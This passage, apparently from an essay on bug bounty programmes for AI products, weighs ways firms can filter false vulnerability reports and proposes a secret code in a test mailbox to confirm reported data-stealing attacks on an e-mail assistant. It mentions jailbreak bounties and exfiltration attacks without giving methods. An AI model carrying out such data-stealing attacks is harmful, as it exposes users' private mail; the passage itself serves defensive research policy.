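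Firms can reduce false reports by requiring a working demonstration, favouring researchers with a good record, or admitting researchers only by invitation. Requiring a demonstration is the fairest option because it tests the report instead of the person. It works equally well against false reports from humans and AI tools, and it lets valid AI-assisted reports through.

Demonstrating a flaw in an AI product can be expensive. Rehberger spent $500 testing one coding agent. Beginners may be unable to afford the repeated attempts needed to establish a success rate, particularly if the reward is uncertain. Developers could give newcomers a small amount of free usage, as Anthropic does for people it accepts into its jailbreak bounty.

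Requiring a minimum reputation is cheaper for the firm, but beginners need accepted reports to earn one. Nine of the hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed said that firms don't take people without a reputation seriously. Honest mistakes also lower a hunter's reputation. On HackerOne, a hunter loses five points for a report that staff judge "not applicable", so a newcomer with one accepted report and two of these would have a total of minus three. Unclear rules about AI flaws make such mistakes more likely.

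Requiring an invitation can also keep newcomers out, but established researchers may like it. Eleven interviewees preferred private programmes and nine preferred public ones. Nine of all those interviewed said that private programmes had fewer competitors. Firms usually invite people with a public record, so firms still need somewhere for newcomers to build one. A strict invitation rule might have kept out the productive newcomers who joined Google's programme after it raised its rewards.

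A firm could instead limit newcomers to one or two open reports at a time. This would stop a single account from flooding the queue while still letting newcomers take part, though spammers might open more accounts.

Firms could make reports of attacks that steal data much easier to check. The maker of Anna's assistant could set up a test mailbox containing a long random code that only the company knows, and let researchers send e-mails to it. If Ben reports the correct code, he must have extracted it, because neither he nor an AI tool could have guessed it. Software could confirm the code within seconds, regardless of Ben's reputation.
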